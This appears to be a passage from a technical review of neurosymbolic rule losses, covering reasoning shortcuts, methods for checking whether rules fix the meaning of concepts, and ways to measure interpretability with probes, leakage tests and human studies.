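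| Model giving advice | Players' accuracy with suggestions only | Accuracy with concepts as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More accurate model | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The improvement was statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.042 on a one-tailed test).

Correcting the concepts was less useful. Players who changed concept values were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't, and some trusted the model too much. In a second study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with a model's help. Only 14 of their 93 changes to concepts altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often made the concepts more accurate but not the model's diagnoses, apparently because the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors.

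People can also overlook what an explanation reveals. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants didn't seem to care whether a concept-based explanation showed that the model had used the background of a scene. So premise 3 can fail because of the people reading the explanation, even when the rules hold and the concepts are correct and stable.

Furby and colleagues trained their models on concept labels, not rules, so their results apply to named concepts in general. Many networks trained with a rule loss are harder to correct. In NeuroShield, the shape and sign-type heads run in parallel, so a person who notices that "round" is wrong can change it to "octagonal", but the predicted sign type stays the same.

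A direct test of premise 3 would be to have people predict the model's answers on new inputs, showing one group the concepts and another only the model's past answers. If the first group did no better, and correcting the concepts didn't improve the labels, the premise would be false for that system. People's accuracy on the task is a less direct measure, because they can make better decisions without understanding the model any better.

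### Premise 4: the features are stable

A stop sign is octagonal in rain, at night and in front of any background, so a network that links the label to the shape should depend less on the background. An attacker may also have to change several of the network's predictions at once, such as the label and the shape, because changing only one would create an obvious contradiction.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* notes that claims of robustness often rest on the ability of symbolic knowledge to regularise training, that is, to discourage the network from fitting accidental patterns. Its backdoor experiments only partly support this inference. The symbolic layer could help substantially when attackers wanted a particular wrong answer, but it gave little protection when they would accept any wrong answer.

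A basic weakness in the inference from rules to stability is that a rule relates the network's answers to each other, not to the pixels. Suppose a bright poster beside the road changes the network's answers from "stop sign" and "octagonal" to "speed limit" and "round". The new answers are wrong but consistent, so the rule loss is low. On photographs without the poster, the same network might obey the rules, have accurate concepts and be easy for people to use. It would then satisfy the first three premises and fail only premise 4.

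Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, looked for this kind of failure in models trained with concept labels. They checked whether the prediction for a concept changed when they did any of the following:

- altered the input adversarially outside the region that shows the concept
- switched to another example in which the concept had the same true value
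- masked a region that belonged to an unrelated concept.

Many of the models failed, sometimes even when the training data contained no misleading correlation. Concept labels alone evidently don't make concepts stable. The study didn't test whether adding rules would help.

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They used the same type of network to process each input, followed by either a symbolic program or more neural layers. The symbolic version was more robust on some tasks, particularly arithmetic over several images, but not on all. When it learned a shortcut, it could be as accurate as the neural version but easier to attack. Premise 2 may therefore matter for robustness as well as interpretability. However, the program also ran at prediction time, so these results don't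 isolate the effect of training with rules on a network.

The decisive test of a rule loss would be to change the background while leaving the sign intact. If the network's concepts and labels change as much as they do when it is trained with λ = 0, the rules haven't made its features more stable.

### A fifth claim: attribution

Even if all four premises hold for a network trained with rules, something other than the rules may have caused the gain. Attribution is the claim that the rules caused it, and not anything added along with them.

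Huang and Raza's heart model shows why this needs a separate test. Along with the rules, they added a loss that used each patient's true diagnosis to pull the representation towards a fixed "high risk" or "low risk" point. The comparison model had neither, so the extra loss alone could have produced the separate clusters.

A network may also learn the rules from ordinary data. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, created artificial tasks in which every correct answer obeyed a known set of rules. They started with a basic network that predicted each output separately, then compared two ways to improve it. One used a solver to replace any invalid answer with the nearest valid one. The other added a sequential model, which was not given the rules and predicted the outputs one at a time, taking the earlier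 ones into account.

On the tasks hardest for the basic network, the solver raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and the sequential model by 7.5. The sequential model broke the rules on 1.1% of inputs, compared with 10.5% for the basic network. The rules helped less when there was more training data. The solver's advantage over the basic network fell from 6.1 points with 400 examples to 1.7 with 16,000.

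Buleshnyi and colleagues didn't test rule losses, so one might behave differently. Still, their results show that a better architecture can produce improvements that people might credit to rules. A rule loss would fail the attribution test if a network with the same additions but no rules, or with scrambled placebo rules, improved just as much.

These are the measurements that test each claim:

| Claim | Measurement |
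| --- | --- |
| 1. The rules hold on new inputs | Rate of rule violations on new inputs, compared with λ = 0, plus the share of real stop signs labelled both "stop sign" and "octagonal" |
| 2. The concepts mean what their names say | Agreement between each concept and labels not used in training, across several seeds |
| 3. The concepts help people | How well people predict the model's answers and correct its mistakes, with and without the concepts |
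| 4. The features are stable | Change in concepts and labels when only irrelevant features change, compared with λ = 0 |
| 5. The rules caused the gain (attribution) | Difference between the real rules and control runs with the same additions but no rules or placebo rules |

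## Checking whether the rules fix what the concepts mean

A rule loss can fix the meaning of a concept only if every other meaning would raise the loss. For a small problem, researchers can check this before training by listing the concepts' possible meanings and crossing out those that contradict the rules or the labels.

### A two-bit example

Suppose a network receives two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1, and the same classifier reads both. The only label for each pair is a number calculated from the two digits. The classifier could read the digits correctly, read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, call everything 0, or call everything 1.

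The table shows what each of these would produce for the image pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In one version of the task, the label is the XOR of the digits (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). In the other, it is their sum.

| What the classifier does | XOR answers | Sum answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the digits correctly | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Flips them | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
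| Calls everything 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Calls everything 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

When the label is the XOR of two binary digits, two of the four possible mappings from true to predicted digits fit every label, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1. A network that learns the swap predicts every label correctly while misreading every digit, and more images with XOR labels won't reveal the error. When the label is the sum of the digits, only the correct mapping fits.

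This result for the sum depends partly on the data and the architecture. If every training pair contained one 0 and one 1, the sum would always be 1 and flipping would fit again. If a single network processed both images together, it could output any of the four digit pairs for each of the four image pairs, giving 256 possible mappings. Sixteen of these fit the XOR labels. Four fit the sums, because the network can now output (0,1) as (1,0), or the reverse, without changing the total.

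### Shortcuts as optima of the loss

The flipped reading is a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts, given the input, that makes the training labels as likely as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

Making the labels as likely as possible is the same as minimising the usual task loss, so a shortcut can minimise the loss as well as the intended solution does. In the XOR example, both have a task loss and a rule loss of zero, so their total losses are equal for any rule weight λ, and training can settle on either. Marra and colleagues attribute reasoning shortcuts to this gap between the optimal solution and the intended meaning.

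The definition leads to a way of counting shortcuts. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports for it, and β the rule that computes the label from the concepts. The number of optimal mappings is:

**the number of mappings α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data**

This count includes the intended mapping, α(g) = g, so the number of shortcuts is one less. The formula assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It counts only mappings that always give the same answer for the same true concepts. With the semantic loss, any mixture of two optimal mappings is also optimal, provided the network can express it. But if the intended mapping is the only one counted, no mixture can be a shortcut either, as the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues explains.

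Shortcuts are common in trained networks as well as possible in theory. In the 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on the XOR of three bits and on the sum of two handwritten digits, with every combination of concepts in the training data. They kept only runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly, 30 for each system and task:

| System | Runs with a shortcut, XOR | Runs with a shortcut, sum |
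| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% |

When the networks had to process each concept separately, none of the runs had a shortcut. The same change wouldn't have prevented a shortcut in the two-bit XOR, because flipping both bits leaves the XOR unchanged. Flipping all three bits changes whether their total is odd or even, so a network that did this would get the labels wrong.

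### Vacuous satisfaction

A network that never predicts "stop sign" vacuously satisfies the rule "stop sign implies octagonal". Labelled data can prevent this because such a network, unlike one that flips the digits, gets labels wrong.

Take a photograph labelled "stop sign", and let A and B be the network's values for "stop sign" and "octagonal". With the semantic loss, the total for this photograph is:

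**total loss = −log A − λ log(1 − A(1 − B))**

The total is zero only when A and B are both 1. Setting A to 0 satisfies the rule but makes the first term infinite, so never predicting "stop sign" is no longer an optimum. The rule can still push A down during training. If the network hasn't yet learned the shape and B is stuck at 0, the total is lowest at A = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for λ = 0.1, 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.09 for λ = 10. For an unlabelled photograph, the first term disappears and the total is zero when A = 0.

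Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested a case where one class had no labels. They removed every label for the digit 6 from a set of handwritten digits and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 after a half-turn, it is a 6. The networks also saw unlabelled sixes and rotated copies of them. These are some of the results on test images:

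| Method | Overall accuracy | Rotated sixes not called 9 | Sixes recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

Without the rule, the network classified two thirds of the rotated sixes as 9s. With the semantic loss, it never made this mistake and so satisfied the rule completely, but it still didn't recognise a single 6. DeepStochLog, which combines neural networks with a probabilistic grammar, mostly avoided the problem.

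The training set contained labelled nines, but they didn't stop the networks from suppressing "9" on rotated sixes. This is probably because a rotated six doesn't look exactly like a handwritten nine, so a network can treat the two differently. To prevent vacuous satisfaction, the labels need to cover the kind of image the rule applies to.

Even when stop signs are labelled, a network can satisfy the rule that stop signs are octagonal by classifying every photograph as octagonal. Preventing this requires shape labels or further rules.

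### Listing the mappings before training

The two-bit table is a small case of a general procedure:

1. Write down each concept, its possible values, and the rules that connect the concepts to the labels.
2. List the combinations of true concepts that occur in the training data.
3. List the mappings from true concepts to reported concepts that the architecture allows.
4. Cross out any mapping that gives a wrong label, breaks a rule or contradicts a concept label for any combination in step 2.
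5. Compare the mappings that remain. The rules don't fix the concepts on which these mappings disagree.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Take the earlier driving rule, to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, with all four combinations in the training data. The answer depends on what the network's two concept units can see:

- **Both units can use the whole image.** Of 256 mappings, 27 fit. An empty road with no red light has one valid reading, but the network can report each of the other three situations as any of those three (3 × 3 × 3).
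- **Each unit copies one of the two facts.** Two of four mappings fit, the intended one and the one that swaps pedestrians with red lights.
- **Each unit can see only its own part of the scene.** Only the intended mapping fits, out of 16.

The last result applies only if the architecture separates the inputs. In driving scenes, a person or a tool must first locate the objects, and Marconato and colleagues warn in their 2025 overview that automatic tools can introduce errors.

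The same procedure works for a traffic sign classifier with labels for all 43 sign types, no labels for shape, and the single rule "stop sign implies octagonal". If the "octagonal" unit depends only on the sign type, it must be on for stop signs but can be on or off for each of the other 42 types. About 4.4 trillion (2^42) mappings from sign type to the unit's value therefore satisfy the rule. If a table gives the shape of every sign type, only one mapping remains.

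Even then, the unit might not respond to shape. The stop sign is the only octagonal sign in the German benchmark, so a unit that responds to the word "STOP" produces the same output there as one that detects eight sides. Telling them apart would require adding an octagonal sign that isn't a stop sign to the list in step 2, and photographs of it to the training data.

A faster test exists for networks that apply the same classifier to every part of the input, as in the two-bit example. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth showed in 2023 that it is enough to consider inputs in which every part has the same value. If different values always give different labels, a low label error guarantees a low concept error. The sum passes because (0,0) gives 0 and (1,1) gives 2, but XOR fails because both give 0. The guarantee is fairly loose, because for two concepts the bound on the concept error shrinks only with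 the square root of the label error.

### Checking larger problems by computer

Listing mappings by hand soon becomes impossible. Four yes-or-no concepts have 16 combinations, and a network that can map each combination to any of the 16 has 16¹⁶ possible mappings, about 18 billion billion.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts. Some use arithmetic on handwritten digits, others use logical patterns in scenes of coloured shapes, and two involve driving. Its countrss tool expresses the conditions on a mapping as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. The tool assumes that the network processes the concepts separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers.

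In April 2026, Takemura and colleagues instead treated the problem as a puzzle in which each network output must be matched to a concept without breaking any constraint, and asked whether the intended solution is the only one. They began with a simple condition called discrimination, which requires that swapping any two concept values in a valid mapping makes it invalid. They proved that discrimination is necessary for uniqueness if each output must match a different concept, but that it isn't sufficient.

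Their counterexample has three outputs with the values 0, 1 and 2. Each output must be one more than the output before it, counting 0 as the number after 2. The intended solution is (0, 1, 2), and exchanging any two values breaks a constraint. But (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which rotate all three values, also satisfy every constraint. Someone who checked only for swaps would miss both shortcuts.

Their algorithm therefore searches for every kind of alternative using answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds every solution to a set of constraints. The program encodes the constraints, excludes the intended mapping and searches for any other solution. If there is none, the constraints fix the concepts. Otherwise, a repair algorithm picks an output that the shortcut gets wrong, adds a constraint fixing that output to its correct value, and searches again. Each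 round removes at least one shortcut, so the process ends, though it may add more constraints than necessary.

Deciding whether a problem is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative mapping quickly proves that a shortcut exists, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that there are none. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard when the constraints come from a fixed list. In practice the searches were quick, taking about half a second at most on eight rsbench tasks, although the solver stopped once it had found 10,000 alternatives:

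| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only | Constraints added by repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (3D objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
| BDD-OIA (real driving scenes) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
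| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving scenes) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |

All eight tasks had shortcuts when any mapping was allowed. Requiring a one-to-one mapping eliminated the shortcuts in only two tasks. The repairs for Kandinsky and BDD-OIA added one constraint for every output, which amounts to specifying the meaning of every concept by hand. Constraining randomly chosen outputs repaired CLE4EVR in 80% of runs, with about seven constraints for its eight outputs. No repair worked for SDD-OIA.

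The figures for the last four tasks are less reliable than those for the digits. Takemura and colleagues used two to eight made-up examples for each of these four tasks instead of the full training data, so the true numbers of shortcuts could be lower. They also reduced the size of the Kandinsky problem.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found a deeper problem with these four. Takemura and colleagues' theory assumes that all outputs share one list of values, but in CLE4EVR some outputs are colours and others are shapes or materials. Their symmetry analysis tests whether one valid mapping is just a relabelled version of another. To apply the original definition, Xu padded the separate lists to the same length. With this padding, 90.91% of pairs of valid mappings in CLE4EVR were not related by any symmetry, compared with 0% when each output had its own list. The padded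 result also depended on the order of the attributes in a configuration file. Such a check therefore needs a separate set of values for each concept.

Xu also compared the theory with trained networks, using ten seeds for each of several digit arithmetic tasks. In 94 cases a network got the label right from the wrong digits, and in all of them the digits had to multiply to zero. If a product is zero, one digit must be 0 but the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, every shortcut moved with it. Twelve other target values were also ambiguous in theory but produced no shortcuts. Ordinary misreadings of digits would have produced about 6.2 correct labels from wrong digits per seed, compared with the 9.4 observed, so a list of valid mappings predicts where shortcuts will appear better than it predicts how often.

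### Concept labels and reconstruction

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. Each label rules out every mapping that disagrees with it. In the four-digit example from Takemura and colleagues, two labels are enough to identify the right mapping among the eight valid ones. They request a label for the output on which the remaining mappings disagree most. In the worst case, though, someone has to label every combination of concepts.

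Reconstruction needs no labels. It adds a second network, a decoder, that is trained to redraw the input from the concepts and some information about style. If the classifier identifies both 2 and 5 as "4", the decoder can't distinguish them, so the loss rises. But the decoder can learn a consistent swap of 2 and 5, so reconstruction doesn't rule out that shortcut or the flipped bits in the XOR example. Redrawing a street is much harder than redrawing a handwritten digit, which makes reconstruction impractical for many real images.

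Marconato and colleagues (2023) tested both on MNIST-EvenOdd. The task is to add two digits, but training includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. A network can exchange the even digits for the odd ones and still get every training sum right. The table gives the F1 score for the concepts, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The entropy term penalizes a network for using some digits more often than others.

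| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Of the three systems, only the semantic loss uses the rules purely as a training penalty. Without any remedy, the network trained with it scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. No remedy was enough alone, and the best combination for the semantic loss still left many digits wrong.

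On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while its score for choosing the right action fell from 71.4 to 68.2. A network trained on the concept labels alone had a concept score of 60.3, so the traffic rules added almost nothing to the quality of the concepts once those labels were available.

### Training on several tasks

A network that uses the same concepts for two tasks must satisfy both sets of rules. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits to predict the sum, the product or both. With the sum alone, the concept score was 0.0 for all three systems. With the product alone it was between 37.6 and 78.1, and with both it was at least 98.3. This approach requires a second set of labels and a task that removes the right ambiguities, which takes work to find.

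That choice is easy to get wrong. Four readings fit the sums and products of the digit pairs (4,5) and (3,2), though the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues uses them as an example in which only the intended reading fits. A classifier that swaps 4 with 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and swapping 3 with 2 also leaves the labels unchanged. Also asking whether the first digit is larger would leave only the intended reading. Listing the mappings takes a few minutes here and reveals the mistake before anyone collects labels.

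### Making the uncertainty visible

If nobody can remove a shortcut, it helps to know which concepts it affects. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several concept extractors, with a loss term that pushes them towards different solutions, and averages their answers. In the XOR example, one extractor might read the digits correctly and another might flip them. Both give the right label, but their average for each digit is 0.5, so a user can see that the digit readings aren't trustworthy. If a single network with independent outputs gave each digit 0.5, it would also give the wrong XOR label half the probability.

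According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, five to ten extractors are enough in practice, and BEARS exposes affected concepts better than other methods of estimating uncertainty. Its estimates also help people choose which concepts to label, so they need fewer labels. But BEARS doesn't correct the concepts, and it multiplies the computation needed for training.

A check that takes less work is to train several ordinary networks with different seeds and compare their concepts on the same images. If they all fit the labels but differ on a concept, the rules and labels haven't fixed its meaning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every network may have learned the same shortcut.

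### Changing how the rules reach the network

Takemura and Inoue's matrix method, published in July 2026, changes how the rules act on the network. Each possible fact, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", has its own entry in a list of numbers. Multiplying this list by a matrix of rules shows which rules the network has broken, and the gradient goes directly to the entries responsible.

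They tested it on MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4 and starts with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These fix the meanings of 0 and 1, but a network could read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the intended reading. NeurASP, another system in the comparison, connects a neural network to an answer set solver. The figures are the percentages of digits that each method read correctly:

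| Method | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP, every digit pair written out | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, general addition rule | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images, so a network that classified only those two digits correctly would score about 41%. Zeros alone make up 19.1%, which suggests that the networks at the bottom of the table classified every image as 0.

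After the fifth sum, only one reading of the digits fits, yet most of the methods still got most digits wrong. A unique reading guarantees that the model learns the right concepts only if training reaches the optimum, which it often didn't here.

The matrix method also received rules in a very informative form. They specify that a sum of 5 must come from a 2 and a 3, in that order, which is close to labelling the digits. Writing out the digit pairs raised NeurASP's accuracy with five sums from 41.1% to 97.4%. Some of the matrix method's advantage over the semantic loss may therefore come from how much its rules reveal about the digits.

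## Measuring whether the representation is easier to interpret

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a person if the two reach the same conclusions from the same inputs. Suppose a network reports "octagonal" and "red" for a photograph. If a person infers "stop sign" from those two words, the network should give that answer too. By this definition, interpretability depends on the person, and it comes in degrees because the two may agree on some inputs and not others. Nobody can check every input, because even an image of 100 black or white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

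Researchers therefore use indirect measurements. Each one needs a comparison with an otherwise identical network trained with λ = 0, and preferably with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

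### Clusters in a plot

The weakest evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the latent space in which similar inputs form clusters, like those in the papers on NeuroShield and the heart model. Such a plot discards most of the information in a 512-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two directions along which the points vary most, but the shape of a sign may vary along others. Another method, t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but the sizes of its clusters and the gaps between them mean little, and different settings can produce a different picture.

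Even real clusters of sign types mostly show that the network learned its task, because any accurate sign classifier has to place the types where its last layer can separate them. The clusters don't show that the latent space has a direction for "octagonal". A better approach is to measure the separation in all 512 dimensions, on new photographs and for several seeds.

### Rule satisfaction on new photographs

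Counting how often a network obeys the rules on new photographs is easy but circular as evidence of interpretability, because training minimised something very close to the number of violations. The octagon head described earlier would get a perfect score even though it is only a copy of the stop-sign head with a lower threshold.

The result also depends on which photographs the researcher includes. Suppose a network labels 200 of 10,000 photographs "stop sign" and calls 40 of them "not octagonal". It breaks the rule on 0.4% of all the photographs but on 20% of those it labels "stop sign". The 20% figure is more useful, because the network cannot break the rule on the other 9,800 photographs.

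### Concept accuracy

A more direct check is to compare each concept with true labels for new photographs. Plain accuracy is misleading when a concept is rare. If 2% of the photographs show octagonal signs, a unit that never reports an octagon is right 98% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this:

**balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of octagonal signs detected + share of other signs correctly rejected)**

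The useless unit scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 50%, the same as guessing.

A model that relies on a reasoning shortcut can still score well if two properties always appear together in the test photographs, as the word "STOP" and the octagonal shape do in the German benchmark. A researcher could separate them by painting out the word in some of the stop-sign photographs.

Concept accuracy also measures only the output of a head. To test a claim about the latent space, a researcher has to examine the 512 numbers directly.

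### Probes and random labels

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from frozen representations. A linear probe calculates:

**p = sigmoid(w · z + b)**

Here z is the list of 512 numbers, w is a list of 512 weights and b is an offset. The researcher fits w and b on some photographs and measures accuracy on others. If the probe is accurate, a single direction in the latent space is enough to recover the concept.

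A probe can also succeed by memorising the answers. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in language models. They gave each word an arbitrary label, then trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Since the labels meant nothing, the probe's accuracy showed how much it could memorise. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

**selectivity = accuracy on the real concept − accuracy on random labels**

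For traffic signs, a researcher could count the triangular sign types, choose the same number of types at random, and train a probe to recognise that random group. These numbers are invented to show how the comparison works:

| Network | Probe | "Triangular" | Random group of types | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without rules | Linear | 97% | 94% | 3 points |
| With rules | Linear | 98% | 84% | 14 points |
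| With rules | Two layers | 99% | 98% | 1 point |

Accuracy on the real concept is almost the same for both networks. The linear probe's selectivity is much higher for the network with rules, which would suggest that this network groups triangular signs together more than it groups arbitrary types. The two-layer probe does not show this difference because it is flexible enough to learn almost any grouping.

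Selectivity would also rise if rule training made the network worse at telling sign types apart, because random groups would become harder to recognise. The researcher should therefore also report accuracy on the sign types, and average over several random groups.

A harder test is to train the probe on some triangular sign types and evaluate it on others. The probe should pass if it found a direction for shape, but not if it memorised individual types. This test doesn't work for "octagonal" in the German benchmark, which has only one octagonal sign type.

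### Leakage

A concept unit can be accurate and still carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network scores "round" at about 0.97 for 30 km/h signs and 0.93 for 50 km/h signs. Both scores indicate a round sign, but a later layer could use the difference to distinguish the two speed limits. Someone who thought that this layer used only the sign's shape would misunderstand the model.

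One way to measure leakage is to train two small classifiers to predict the sign type. One receives the true concepts and the other receives the network's concept scores:

**leakage = accuracy from the scores − accuracy from the true concepts**

If the two speed limits are equally common and share every listed attribute, a classifier given the true concepts can do no better than 50% accuracy. If a classifier given the scores instead reaches 85%, the leakage is 35 percentage points.

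Barbiero and colleagues define the ideal without referring to a particular classifier. They call a label conditionally interpretable given a set of concepts if, once those concepts are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

Low leakage alone is weak evidence that a unit is interpretable, because a unit that gives every photograph the same score leaks nothing. Errors in the concepts can also hide leakage by making the classifier that uses the scores less accurate. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes small differences, such as that between 0.97 and 0.93, but the pattern of mistakes may still reveal something about the label.

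A rule loss could increase leakage because it makes the concept scores depend partly on the network's confidence in the label, which can let information about the label into the concept units. Comparing the network's leakage with that of the λ = 0 network would show whether this happens.

### Changing a concept

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To find out whether a concept affects the label, a researcher has to change the concept and check whether the label changes. In a design that computes the label from the concepts, this only requires overwriting the concept's value. With parallel heads like NeuroShield's, the researcher has to change the representation that the heads share.

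The rule "roadworks sign implies triangular" is a better test case than the stop-sign rule, because the benchmark has many triangular signs. A probe can learn the shape from the other types, without any roadworks photographs. The researcher then moves each roadworks photograph to the opposite side of the probe's boundary:

**z′ = z − 2(w · z + b)w / |w|²**

This edit reverses the sign of the probe's raw score, so a photograph that the probe rated 0.9 for "triangular" now gets 0.1. If the network follows the rule, its probability for "roadworks" should fall. The reverse edit, which adds "triangular" to a round sign, shouldn't produce "roadworks" in particular, since the rule allows many other triangular signs.

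Suppose this edit lowers the probability of "roadworks" from 0.95 to 0.25, while an equally large move along the direction for a random group of types lowers it to 0.85. The concept-specific effect is the difference between the two drops, 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. If the same calculation gives 0.55 for the network trained without rules, the rules added only 0.05 to the effect.

These edits can mislead if they create representations that no photograph would produce. The output may then change because the heads receive values unlike those they were trained on. A researcher can reduce this risk by making smaller edits and checking that unrelated answers, such as the colour, stay the same.

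### Asking people to predict and correct the model

The measurement closest to Barbiero and colleagues' definition is how well people can predict the model's answers. Participants see a new photograph with the model's concept outputs, then predict which sign type the model will choose. Their score is the share of predictions that match the model's answer.

The choice of photographs matters because a person can score well without using the concepts. Someone who ignores them and names every sign correctly will score 90% if the model is right on 90% of the photographs, but only 50% if the model is right on half of them, which leaves room for useful concepts to raise the score.

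Furby and colleagues' Blackjack study tested concepts in general. To test the effect of the rules, a researcher should show one group concepts from the network trained with the rules and another group concepts from the λ = 0 network, in the same format. The two networks will make different mistakes, so the researcher also needs to match the difficulty of the photographs the two groups see.

Participants can also correct concepts that look wrong. The researcher should count both the wrong labels that become right and the right labels that become wrong, because corrections that fix ten labels and break ten others don't improve accuracy.

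Human studies are expensive, so some researchers use a language model instead. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model written descriptions of individual neurons in a language model. The judge was 95% accurate at predicting whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to reject than text on a similar subject.

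In a stricter test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that the method could in principle repair. The result is good evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but not that a person could use them to predict the whole model's behavior.

### What networks learn without rules

Xiong's results for language models suggest that networks trained without rules can already have readable structure. Several other recent studies point to a fairly high baseline of interpretability.

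In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a short formula could replace the part of a network that produces its representation. They trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, with no rule loss. Their formula gives each letter a vector f and each position a vector r, combines them with the tensor product (every entry of f times every entry of r), adds up the results and applies a linear transformation:

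**representation = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b**

They fitted the vectors, W and b to match the network's own representations, then fed the formula's output into the rest of the network and counted how often the network still produced the entire correct list. When the positions recorded a letter's distance from both ends of the list, average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and architecture, and 97.3% in the other. Each combination included ten networks with different random starting weights.

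Comparisons with other versions make this more convincing. A version that recorded which letters were present but not their order did badly on all three tasks, but it worked well when the networks were trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. A version with 729 kinds of position did worse than the successful one, which had 21, so the result isn't simply due to having more adjustable numbers.

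McCoy and colleagues also found such structure in seven large language models. By editing a representation, they could make a model behave as though "clever" described the lawyer in a sentence instead of the doctor. But they had to choose the possible positions themselves, and the inputs were already made of symbols. A sign classifier starts with pixels, so its representation of shape might not be as tidy.

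Other studies have looked at individual neurons, the units in a network's hidden layers. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how a researcher treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

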